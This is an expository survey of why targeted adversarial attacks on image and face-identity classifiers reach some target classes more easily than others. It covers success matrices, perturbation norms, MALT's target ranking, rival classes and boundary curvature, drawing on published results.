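# Why targeted adversarial attacks succeed against some classes and fail against others, with face identity classifiers as the main case

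## What a targeted attack is and how its success is counted class by class

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In a targeted adversarial attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong answer the model should give. For example, if the attacker wants a photograph of a cat to be classified as an airplane, the attack fails if the model classifies it as a dog.

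An attacker can make a face recognition model give some wrong names much more easily than others. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) computed the changes to a photograph of the novelist Michael Crichton that would make a model identify him as somebody else. Making the model name the actor A.J. Buckley took a typical change of 0.88 units per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. With the same photograph, model and attack method, making it name the actor Boris Kodjoe took 2.26 units, about two and a half times as much, and a person could see the alteration.

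Targeted attacks may succeed more often against some classes than others for several reasons. A photograph may start out nearer to some classes, a class may occupy an awkwardly shaped region, two classes may resemble each other, or the classifier may tend to mistake images from all kinds of other classes for one particular class. Testing any of these explanations requires numbers for individual classes and for pairs of classes, and these numbers are easy to misread.

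### Scores, boundaries and budgets

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input it computes one raw score per class, the logit, and it outputs the class with the highest. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the difference between two classes' logits is their margin. The first class has a margin of 2 over the second, which makes it exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable.

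The source class is the one an input belongs to, and the target class is the wrong one the attacker wants the model to choose. As the attacker alters the input, the source's margin over the target shrinks to zero and then becomes negative. The decision boundary between two classes consists of the inputs for which they tie for the highest score. Even if the target overtakes the source, a third class may score higher than both, in which case the model is wrong but the targeted attack has failed.

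A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to the input, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses three norms. The L0 norm counts the pixels changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Li and colleagues' pixel units are a rescaled L2 norm that averages the squared changes instead of summing them, so the number does not grow just because the image has more pixels. A perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make under the stated norm.

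An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) notes that this amounts to targeting whichever label is easiest, so an untargeted success rate gives almost no information about the harder labels.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the parameters of the model under attack and uses them to compute how to change each pixel to raise the target's score. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and then tries it on the real one. A target can also be hard to reach in a transfer attack because the class's boundaries differ between the two models. In both kinds of attack, the perturbation is normally made for one input. A universal perturbation is a single change meant to work when added to many inputs,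 such as photographs of one person in different poses and lighting.

### When the classes are people

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) divides face recognition into two designs, closed-set and open-set. A closed-set system is an identity classifier with one output class for each person on a fixed list. Everything above applies directly to it. The model that Li and colleagues attacked is a closed-set system with a list of 2,622 celebrities.

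The open-set design doesn't use a fixed list of identities. Instead, a network learns to turn each face into a vector, called an embedding, so that photographs of the same person have embeddings close together and photographs of different people have embeddings far apart. Verification means deciding whether two faces belong to the same person. The system compares their embeddings and accepts the match if the similarity reaches an acceptance threshold. An attack on this system therefore targets a person rather than a class in the strict sense.

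With either design, an attacker may try to be recognised as a chosen other person (impersonation) or only to avoid being recognised as themselves (dodging). On an identity classifier, impersonation is a targeted attack and dodging is an untargeted one.

### The success matrix

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the model outputs the target class within the budget. A single overall rate hides the unevenness, so the useful object is a success matrix, a table of rates with source classes as rows and target classes as columns. Here is an invented one for three people:

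| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 50% | – | 30% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 70% | – | 55% |
| Column mean | 45% | 75% | 25% | 48.3% |

This differs from an ordinary confusion matrix, which records mistakes on unaltered inputs. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) gives a toy problem with four classes in which the confusion matrix is perfect. But when each input can be moved a fixed distance, about 74% of the points in class 0 can reach class 1, about 14% can reach class 2, and none can reach class 3.

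The matrix's columns show which targets are easy to reach. Attacks aimed at B succeed 75% of the time, while those aimed at C succeed only 25% of the time. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines targeted risk similarly, for one source-target pair, for one target averaged over all sources, and for all pairs together. These averages give every class equal weight so that common classes do not dominate.

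In this table, B is the easiest person to start from and C the hardest, when sources are compared only on targets they share. On target A, B succeeds more often than C (50% against 40%); on target B, A succeeds more often than C (80% against 70%); and on target C, B succeeds more often than A (30% against 20%). The row means give the opposite order, with C highest at 55% and B lowest at 40%, because they average over different targets. Nobody has to impersonate themselves, so B's mean excludes the easiest target, B, and C's mean excludes the hardest, C.

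The remedy is to estimate one adjustment per source and one per target together, so that the overall mean plus the two relevant adjustments comes as close as possible to each of the six rates. Least squares gives source adjustments of 0, +6.7 and −6.7 points for A, B and C, and target adjustments of −3.3, +30 and −26.7 points.

That also settles the remaining question, which pairs are easier than both their source and their target would predict. For A to B the prediction is 48.3 + 0 + 30 = 78.3%, against an actual 80%. All six predictions miss by just 1.7 points, so no pair here is special. Someone who used the raw row and column means would have predicted 36.7% for B to A and then gone looking for the cause of a 13-point affinity that does not exist. The distortion fades as the list of classes grows, since each row leaves out one cell in three here, one in ten for digits and one in 2,622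 for the celebrity classifier. (Adding points is itself crude close to 0% or 100%, where rates have no room to move.)

Real matrices show all three effects. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an early one, for a network that reads handwritten digits. The attack switched pixels fully on, two at a time, until the network output the target digit or 14.5% of the pixels had changed. With roughly 1,000 attempts per pair of source and target digits, about 97% succeeded overall, but the failures were unevenly spread. Digits 1 and 7 were very hard to reach as targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. As sources, 1, 7 and 9 were easy to move and 0, 2 and 8 were hard. The arithmetic just described may partly explain why 1 and 7 were easy sources but hard targets, because an attack that starts from a 1 never has to reach 1.

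*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) contains a similar table of digits, in which the easiest targets were 2, 8 and 3. Only 8 is on both lists. The easiest sources, 1, 9 and 6, overlap more with the earlier list. How easy a digit is to target therefore also depends on the model and the attack. But differences between target classes can hold up well across models when the attack stays the same. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), a transfer attack on five networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes reached "bicycle" between 85.0% and 95.6% of the time, and "road" between 14.6% and 26.5%.

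There is a pair effect when the ranking of source classes by success rate changes from one target class to another. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) tested transfer between models with no classes in common, using the first model's "lizard" as a stand-in for the victim's "snake". The victim labeled attacked pictures of monkeys as snakes 84% of the time and attacked pictures of clothing 32% of the time. Monkeys lost their advantage with a different target, so no single ranking of sources fits both targets.

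### Success at a budget, or the smallest change that works

A target class can also be scored by the minimum perturbation, the smallest change to an input that makes the model output that class. The success rate at a given budget is the share of inputs whose minimum perturbation is within that budget, so the rate rises from about 0% towards 100% as the budget grows from zero. A success matrix shows these rates at a single budget.

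A single summary number can mislead about how hard a target is to reach. Suppose two invented targets, P and Q, are each attacked from the same four photographs. The minimum perturbations are 0.5, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.5 for P, and 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 for Q. With a budget of 1.0, attacks on P succeed half the time and attacks on Q never do. With a budget of 1.5, P is still at 50% but Q is at 100%. Both are at 0% with a budget of 0.4 and at 100% with a budget of 3. Q looks easier on average, with a mean minimum perturbation of 1.25 against 1.5 for P. All these figures are correct, but none of them alone shows that P is easy to reach from two photographs and hard to reach from the other two.

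The same crossing happens with real models, though the published demonstrations compare models rather than targets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) examines two classifiers of small photographs, trained by different methods to resist attack. When each pixel value could change by 1/255 of its range, attacks raised the first model's error to 38% and the second's to 43%. At 8/255 the errors were 92% and 73%, so the first model went from better to clearly worse. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget in an existing ranking, and 17 defences moved by at least five places. The same reasoning applies to targets, since it requires only two curves of different steepness.

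The more common problem is saturation, where success rates are at or near 100% for every target and hide differences in difficulty. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on a ten-class photograph classifier succeeded 100% of the time for the easiest, random and hardest targets, but the average change required was 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51 respectively (with pixel values running from 0 to 1). The number of trial images an attack needs can also vary between targets with similar success rates. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), easy targets and a standard set of benchmark targets both gave 100% success and the hardest gave 97%, while the average number of trial images sent to the victim model rose from 1.02 to 1.64 to 2.20. For attacks with no limit on the change, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends measuring the size of the change, because the success rate should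 always be 100%.

Average minimum perturbations can also mislead when they leave out failed attacks. Carlini and Wagner tried several mathematical formulations of their attack on images of digits. One of the weaker ones succeeded 80% of the time for the easiest targets, 44% for random targets and 18% for the hardest, with average changes of 4.55, 3.22 and 2.93. These averages covered only successes, so they excluded more of the difficult images as the targets got harder. The best formulation never failed, and its averages rose with difficulty, from 1.94 to 3.47 to 6.03.

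An attack can also fail to find a small perturbation that exists. The size of the perturbation it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum, and its success rate is a lower limit on what a better attack would achieve. A column may therefore look hard because the search was weak.

### Who picks the target

Most papers report one average, which depends on the cells the experimenter chose to include. Carlini and Wagner defined three options, and later work still uses versions of them. In the average case, the target is a random wrong class. In the best case, the experimenter attacks every wrong class and reports the one that was easiest for the attacker, and in the worst case, the hardest. Attacking every wrong class takes too long when there are 1,000 classes, so for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they sampled 100 targets per image.

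For the rows of the invented table, the three options give 48.3%, 66.7% and 30%. Choosing the best or worst target separately for each photograph would spread these figures at least as far apart. A fourth option is to target the next label on the list, as Carlini and Wagner did for one of their illustrations. In the table, the pairs are then A to B, B to C and C to A, which average 50%. Listing the same people in reverse order changes the average to 46.7%. The difference is small here by luck, since a next-label average uses only one cell per row, and which cell it uses depends on the arbitrary numbering of the classes.

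The choice of target labels can change the measured success rate considerably. Zeng and colleagues ran one transfer attack from one model to three others and averaged 47.0% success with random targets, but 31.3% with the labels the model had considered least likely. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) reports that results with random targets also fluctuate depending on which targets are drawn, since a cat is easier to pass off as a dog than as an airplane.

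The "hardest" target can mean two things. Carlini and Wagner's worst case is the target that proved hardest after they had tried them all. The least likely label is a guess at the hardest target, made from the model's scores before any attack. The guess may be good, but an experiment that picks its hard targets by initial score cannot be evidence that initial score predicts hardness.

Success against hard target classes also depends on the attack method. On the photograph classifier where their own attack always succeeded, Carlini and Wagner also ran the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. It succeeded on 99% of images in the best case, 51% in the average case and 1% in the worst, even though they set no limit on the size of the change and tried many step sizes. An iterated version, which takes many small steps, reached 100% in all three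 cases. The hard targets were therefore within reach, but a single straight step usually missed them.

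## How far an image is from a chosen class

The simplest explanation for a hard target is that the image starts far from the boundary between its predicted class and the target class. In a linear classifier, this distance has an exact formula, which also shows why the wrong class with the highest logit is not always the nearest.

### The distance in a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Class i has a weight vector wᵢ, with one weight per pixel value, and a constant bᵢ:

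zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

Call the source class s and the target class t, so that the source's margin over the target is zₛ − zₜ. Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the source's logit by wₛ · δ and the target's by wₜ · δ, so the new margin is

(zₛ − zₜ) − (wₜ − wₛ) · δ

The image reaches the boundary when this is zero. Many perturbations achieve that, and the shortest one in the L2 norm points straight along wₜ − wₛ, because anything at right angles to that direction adds length without closing the margin. Each unit of length in that direction closes the margin by ‖wₜ − wₛ‖, the L2 norm of the weight difference. Therefore

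distance to the boundary = (zₛ − zₜ) / ‖wₜ − wₛ‖

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, call the top of this fraction a "distance", which is the gap in logits that the attack has to close. They call the bottom a "speed", which is how fast the gap closes as the image changes. Their printed formula is confusing because it subtracts the source's logit from the target's. Every ratio is then negative, so the smallest ratio, which the lemma selects, would belong to the farthest class. If the margin is written as a positive number, the smallest ratio belongs to the nearest class, as they intend.

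Suppose target A's logit is 2 below the source's and the difference between their weight vectors has a norm of 1. A's boundary is then 2 units away. Target B's logit is 5 below the source's, but its weight difference has a norm of 5, so its boundary is only 1 unit away. If these are the only three classes, softmax gives the source 87.6%, A 11.8% and B 0.6%. A is about 20 times as probable as B, but reaching B takes half as large a change. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can reach B but not A.

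*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) points out that if every weight difference had the same norm, ranking classes by logit would also rank them by distance. So in a linear classifier, confidence is a misleading guide to distance only to the extent that these norms differ between targets. The norm is small when the source and target have similar weight vectors, since a change to the image that raises one logit then raises the other too. Two dog breeds might have such similar vectors, in which case a photograph of one breed may give the other a high logit, but changing the image closes the remaining gap slowly.

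The right speed also depends on the norm used for the budget. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel value by the full allowance in the helpful direction, so the margin closes by the allowance times the sum of the absolute weight differences. That sum replaces the L2 norm in the denominator. For example, two targets might both trail by 3, one with a weight difference of 3 at a single pixel value and the other with a difference of 1 at each of nine pixel values, with no differences elsewhere. Both L2 norms are 3, so both targets are 1 unit away under L2. Under L∞, the sums are 3 and 9, so the distances are 1 and 1/3, and a ranking of targets by distance therefore applies only to the norm used to compute it.

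The formula gives the exact minimum perturbation for the nearest wrong class. For any other target it gives a lower bound, because a third class may still score higher than the target after a perturbation of that size.

### From weights to gradients

In a neural network, the nearest equivalent to a fixed weight vector for a class is the gradient of that class's logit, which gives the rate at which the logit changes with each pixel value. This gradient can vary from image to image. Replacing the weight difference with the difference between the two classes' gradients gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary.

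For many networks, the estimate is exact over a short range. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that combine weighted sums with switching operations such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks divide the space of possible images into flat-sided cells, and inside each cell the network is a linear classifier. The estimate stays exact until the perturbation crosses into another cell, where the gradients change.

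An attack can cope with this by recalculating as it goes. The untargeted attack in *DeepFool* (2015) approximates every boundary as flat at the current image, steps to the nearest one and then makes a new approximation from there. Melamed and colleagues make the calculation only once, at the original image, and use it to decide which classes are worth attacking. Their method, MALT, gives each candidate target the score

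(zₛ − zₜ) / ‖∇zₛ − ∇zₜ‖

where ∇z is the gradient of a logit, and the sign is again the positive one. Calculating a gradient for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would be slow. MALT therefore takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, re-ranks them by score, and attacks the nine that appear nearest. For the attack itself it uses APGD, a white-box method that follows the gradient over many small steps.

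The number nine comes from AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks for testing how well a model resists them. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On some ImageNet photographs, all of AutoAttack's methods failed, but MALT succeeded with a class whose logit ranked too low for AutoAttack's targeted attacks to try it. Melamed and colleagues show one photograph where the successful target had the 18th-highest logit and another where it had the 52nd-highest.

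### What better targeting gained

Such photographs are rare. Melamed and colleagues compared the two methods on nine models trained to resist attack, counting the test images each model still classified correctly. On ImageNet, with pixel values allowed to change by up to 4/255 of their range, one of the strongest models correctly classified 59.90% of images under AutoAttack and 59.84% under MALT. Across the five ImageNet models, the difference was between 0.02 and 0.06 percentage points, or one to three images in a test set of 5,000. Across four models for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, pixel values could change by up to 8/255 and the difference ranged from zero to 0.07 points, or at most seven images in 10,000.

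MALT also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. Its gains on CIFAR-100 are less certain. The APGD attack has a random element, and Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each CIFAR-100 model and kept the best result, while they took AutoAttack's figures from a public leaderboard. Keeping the best of five runs could account for a difference of a few images.

The larger benefit was speed. MALT ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100. It saves time by leaving out three of AutoAttack's attacks, which its better choice of targets makes unnecessary. Both methods run the same attack against nine targets, which uses up to 1,800 forward or backward passes through the network per image. Re-ranking adds 100 passes, bringing MALT's total to at most 1,900. The three extra attacks add up to 7,927, bringing AutoAttack's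 total to as many as 9,727.

Holding the attack fixed gives a cleaner test of the ranking. On one ImageNet model, Melamed and colleagues ran APGD against nine targets, once in order of MALT's score and once in order of logit. MALT's order produced more successes in total, and a much larger share of them came on the first target. This is the most direct evidence that the speed term helps predict which targets are easy to reach, beyond what can be predicted from the logits alone.

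Two other results from the same model show limits to what MALT's ranking of target classes adds. Scoring all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100 left the model's accuracy under attack unchanged at 59.84%. The logits could therefore narrow 1,000 classes to 100 with no visible loss, even though they were a poor guide to the best nine. When Melamed and colleagues kept MALT's targets but replaced APGD with another attack, FAB, the model still classified 60.64% of images correctly. FAB succeeded on 40 fewer of the 5,000 images than APGD did with the same targets, while MALT with APGD succeeded on only three more than AutoAttack.

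### Whether the path is straight enough

A score calculated at the original image is useful only if the gradients there still roughly apply along the way to the boundary. Melamed and colleagues argue that networks are almost linear at the scale where adversarial examples lie, which they call mesoscopic. This scale lies between the area very close to an image, where a ReLU network is exactly linear, and the whole space of images, where it is far from linear.

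To test this, they moved images to the edge of the attack budget in 100 equal steps and measured how much the gradient had changed, as a fraction of its original size. When the images moved in random directions, the gradient changed very little. When they moved along the original gradient, the direction an attacker cares about, each step still changed the gradient little, but the changes added up to a noticeably larger total.

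They find a comparison between datasets reassuring. Their definition of near-linearity requires the fractional change to shrink, or at least not grow, as images get larger. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values and a CIFAR-100 input has 3,072, yet the average fractional change was nearly the same. This is thin evidence about the effect of size, because the two models compared also differ in design and training data.

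They also plotted the logits along the path to an adversarial example beside the straight lines that the original gradients predict, and the two looked much alike in their examples. The match was worse for the photograph whose successful target ranked 52nd. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If that is right, the score's assumption of linearity is weakest for the images where a good choice of target matters most. The ranking can still be correct despite a fair amount of curvature. For example, if the speeds towards all the targets fall by half on the way, every distance estimate is wrong but the order stays the same.

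There is also a theorem for a much simpler network, with one hidden layer and a single output, trained by gradient descent to separate two classes. All the training images lie in a flat subspace, meaning that they vary in only some of the directions that the pixel values allow. Gradient descent adjusts each hidden unit's weights by adding multiples of the training images, so it never changes the part of the weights at right angles to the subspace, which keeps its small random starting values. A perturbation at right angles to the subspace is multiplied only by that part of the weights, so it barely changes the input to any hidden unit unless it is very long. Since each unit responds almost as before, the gradient barely changes either.

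The theorem concerns the part of the gradient at right angles to the data. With high probability over the random starting weights, the change in this part, as a fraction of its size, shrinks towards zero as the number of pixel values d grows. The theorem requires the perturbation's length to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of directions outside the subspace. That number must grow in proportion to d, and the number of hidden units must grow at least as fast. Each hidden unit must have a smooth response whose slope never falls below some fixed positive value, which rules out ordinary ReLU. Only the first layer's weights may change in training.

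These conditions are very different from those of the deep networks in the experiments, and a network with one output has no wrong classes to rank. The theorem does show how gradients could stay steady over the length of an adversarial change, but the evidence for using the score on real classifiers still comes from the measurements.

### How well the model's first guess predicts ease

An attacker who sees only a model's output probabilities cannot calculate the speed term and has to choose a target by confidence alone. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026), the most closely related recent work on choosing targets, suggests that confidence often works well enough. Tariolle and Yger studied attacks on ImageNet classifiers. These attacks make random changes to an image and keep the ones that help. An attack counted as successful if it produced any wrong answer, so the target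 only guided the search and the attack did not have to reach it.

On ResNet-50, a standard classifier, two attacks succeeded far more often when aimed at the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability on the unaltered image (79% and 96%), than at a random wrong class (14% and 53%). With no target, they succeeded 43% and 81% of the time. Starting without a target and then committing to whichever wrong class was leading did little better than aiming at the runner-up (80% and 96%), although committing after only five steps raised the second attack's success rate to 99%.

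This does not show that the runner-up is the easiest target. Tariolle and Yger compared the runner-up with the class that an untargeted attack eventually reaches, and they note that a target chosen by geometry might be closer. They did not test MALT's score.

They also tested two adversarially trained models (trained on attacked images), and the choice of target made no significant difference. For most of the 50 test images, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never did. MALT's small gains fit this pattern, since all nine of its models were built to resist attack. Re-ranking might matter more on ordinary models when the budget is tight, but Melamed and colleagues did not test any ordinary models.

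Ngnawé and colleagues measured a related connection across images instead of targets. They ranked 10,000 test images by the source's margin over the runner-up and by the smallest change an attack needed to produce any wrong answer. On most of the attack-resistant models they tried, the two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was much weaker on two models. The margin is therefore usually a good guide to which images are fragile. These results don't establish that it is an equally good guide to which target is easiest for a given image, because the comparison always used the runner-up and never ranked rival classes against each other.

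*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) directly tested how the success of transfer attacks varies with the target class's rank. It computed perturbations on ResNet-50 and tried them on another ImageNet classifier, DenseNet-121, with targets from different places in the original ranking. The rows below differ only in the quantity the attack optimizes.

| What the attack optimises | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
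|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 7.0% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 58.8% |
| The target's logit alone | 83.7% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 52.4% |
| Angle to the target's weights | 92.4% | 89.1% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% | 66.3% |

Success is lower for lower-ranked classes in every row, so initial confidence predicts how easy a class is to target on average. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the attack. An attack that minimizes cross-entropy, the usual training objective, raises the target's probability. Once that probability is close to 100% on the model where the attacker computes the perturbation, the gradient nearly vanishes and the attack stops improving, even though a larger margin would help it transfer. Dividing the logits by 5 delays this. It raised success against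 the lowest-ranked class from 7.0% to 58.8%, so a large part of the apparent difficulty of targeting unlikely classes came from the attack.

Rank also matters unevenly along the list. When the attack raised only the target's logit, the success rate fell by half a percentage point between 2nd place and 10th, and by 12.5 points between 800th and 1,000th. A better logit was hardly any advantage near the top, so differences in speed may decide which target is easiest there.

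### From one image to a whole class

MALT's score ranks the targets for a single photograph. It doesn't explain why some classes are hard to reach from most photographs.

Some classes may be harder to target because they occupy less of the space of possible images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* gives a theoretical reason to expect this effect to be modest. In a high-dimensional cube of images with pixel values from 0 to 1, nearly every point lies close to any region that fills half the cube. The share of points farther than ε from such a region in L2 distance is at most exp(−πε²). A smaller region, filling a share V of the cube, has to expand by at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) before it fills half. This bound is 1.48 for a class that fills a thousandth of the cube and only 2.10 for one that fills a millionth, however many pixels the image has. On an ImageNet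 input, a distance of 1.48 is about one brightness level out of 255 per pixel value.

The argument assumes that images are spread fairly evenly through the cube, but real images are not. The paper's measurements show that each class of photographs occupies such a tiny part of the cube that the corresponding guarantee for untargeted attacks becomes vacuous. Its experiments still agree with the prediction. The extra change needed to reach a chosen class, rather than any wrong class, was small and shrank as image size increased. However, a small average can hide large differences between targets, such as the threefold gap between the easiest and hardest in Carlini and Wagner's results.

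The distance formula can help explain such differences because it separates two reasons an image may be far from a class. The class's logit may start far behind the logit of the image's current class, or the gap may close slowly as the image changes. Michael Crichton's photograph needed about 2.6 times as much change to pass as Boris Kodjoe as to pass as A.J. Buckley. If the classifier were linear near the photograph and no third person's logit overtook the others, Kodjoe's logit could have started 2.6 times as far behind Crichton's as Buckley's did and closed the gap at the same rate. It could also have started level with Buckley's and gained on Crichton's 2.6 times as slowly. The logits and gradients at the original photograph could distinguish these cases, but the sizes of the two perturbations cannot.

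The distance for a whole class is the average of the ratios calculated for each image. Suppose a target trails by 2 on one photograph, with a speed of 1, and by 6 on another, with a speed of 6. The distances are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Dividing the average margin of 4 by the average speed of 3.5 gives 1.14, which understates the difficulty by about a quarter. The photograph with the larger margin is easier to attack, so average confidence alone doesn't explain why the target is hard to reach from one photograph and easy from the other.

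## The shape of the target's region: rival classes, curvature and adversarial training

The distance formula compares the target with just the source, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the target scores higher than every other class. In a linear classifier, the images where the target scores higher than a given other class form a half-space, and the target's region is the intersection of these half-spaces. The distance to the boundary with the source is therefore only a lower bound on the distance to the target's region.

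### A third class in the way

Suppose an image has two pixel values, x and y, and the attack starts from the origin with no limits on either value. The source's logit is always 0, a rival's is 5x − 2, and the target's is x + y − 2. At the origin, the rival's and the target's logits are both 2 below the source's.

The target's logit rises fastest when x and y increase equally. Along that path, it equals the source's logit at (1, 1), which is 1.41 units away, as the formula predicts. But the rival's logit at (1, 1) is 3, so the model outputs the rival. The target's logit, x + y − 2, is at least as high as the rival's, 5x − 2, only when y is at least 4x. The nearest point where the target's logit is at least as high as both of the others is (0.4, 1.6), where all three are 0. This point is 1.65 units from the origin, 17% farther than the pairwise distance.

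This can change which target is easier. If another class were 1.5 units away with no rival in front of it, the formula would rank it as the harder target, but it would be the easier one.

A rival class can also make the obvious direction useless. On the straight line from the origin through (1, 1), the rival's score passes the source's after 0.57 units and stays above the target's from then on, so no step along that line, however long, reaches the target. This may partly explain why Carlini and Wagner's single-step attack almost never reached the hardest targets.

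In some linear classifiers, a class has no region. With one pixel value x and logits 2x, −2x and −1, the third class never wins, because one of the other two logits is always at least 0. Yet at x = 1, the formula gives a distance of 1.5 to the third class.

Most rivals that block a target probably add much less distance than the one in the two-pixel example. Suppose the classes' weight vectors all have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, so that an attacker can change one logit without affecting the rest. The source's logit starts at 10, a rival's at 7 and the target's at 2. The shortest way to make the source and target tie is to lower the source's logit by 4 and raise the target's by 4, but they then meet at 6, below the rival. Beating the rival too increases the distance only from 5.66 to 5.72, and even a hundred rivals at 7 would increase it only to 5.83. The rival added more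 distance in the two-pixel example because the changes that raised the target's logit raised the rival's even faster. A rival therefore matters most when its logit rises with the target's, as might happen on an identity classifier when the rival is a third person with features similar to the target's.

In a linear classifier, rival classes never block the nearest wrong class, so they only make farther targets harder to reach. Melamed and colleagues could not detect this effect in their tests of MALT because they counted any wrong answer as a success.

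### Boundaries that stay close in many directions

In a neural network, the boundaries can also bend. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured them around 100 correctly classified test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using ten images from each of its ten classes. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70.

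For each image, they looked for the smallest change that produced any wrong class, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. To see what happened between these directions, they measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random mixtures of them.

The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, mostly over the first few. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 0.25 along the nearest direction cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%. A change of the same size along the tenth direction still cut it to 10.48%. Occasionally, the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous areas around an image, which contradicts earlier suggestions that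 they are isolated points or lie on sharp spikes in the boundary.

These distances have two limitations. The search was approximate, so it may have missed a closer boundary in some directions. The random mixtures also often went outside the permitted pixel range before they reached a boundary, and the averages leave out those cases. For the standard network, that could exclude up to 60% of the mixtures.

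The tenth direction also tests whether the network is close to linear. In a linear classifier with ten classes, only nine differences between weight vectors affect whether the classifier predicts the source class. If pixel limits did not interfere, an exact search would find at most nine directions. The standard network was easy to fool along a tenth, so the linear approximation must fail at quite short distances, unless the first nine directions found by the approximate search were far from optimal.

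The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was closer to linear in this sense. A change of length 1 along the nearest direction cut its accuracy from 90.83% to 36.33%, but a change of the same length along the tenth direction cut it only to 73.57%.

### Which way the boundary curves

Curvature measures how quickly a boundary bends. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so a small circle has high curvature and a straight line has none. A boundary in a space of thousands of pixel values can bend by different amounts in different directions. Mathematicians describe this with principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions.

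The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary the image is on. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image, like the sides of a bowl around something inside it. It is negative where the boundary bends away, so that the wrong class's region bulges towards the image. At the boundary point nearest to the image, the radius of any positive curvature can't be smaller than the distance to the image, because some other point on the boundary would then be nearer.

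They measured curvature in most detail on ResNet-50, using 50 images and ten directions for each. Every boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative in others. On the standard network, the average curvature near adversarial examples tended to be negative. Boundaries between an image and an adversarial example were more curved than boundaries between two ordinary test images. Curvature was much stronger along the directions found by the attack than along random ones.

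Adversarial training moved boundaries farther from the images and flattened them, especially near the images. It changed curvature less along random directions, where the boundaries were already fairly flat. The type of training affected both distance and curvature much more than the choice between the two designs did.

A separate theory also suggests that average smoothness is a poor guide to vulnerability. In the two-class problems studied in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026), the worst-case damage from an attack depends on the direction in which the class probabilities vary least smoothly, even if they are very smooth in every other direction.

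### The classes near an image

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong class lay in each of the 50 directions. They summarized the mix by its entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if the directions are spread evenly over all nine wrong classes.

| Source class | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | WideResNet-70, standard | WideResNet-70, adversarially trained |
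|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

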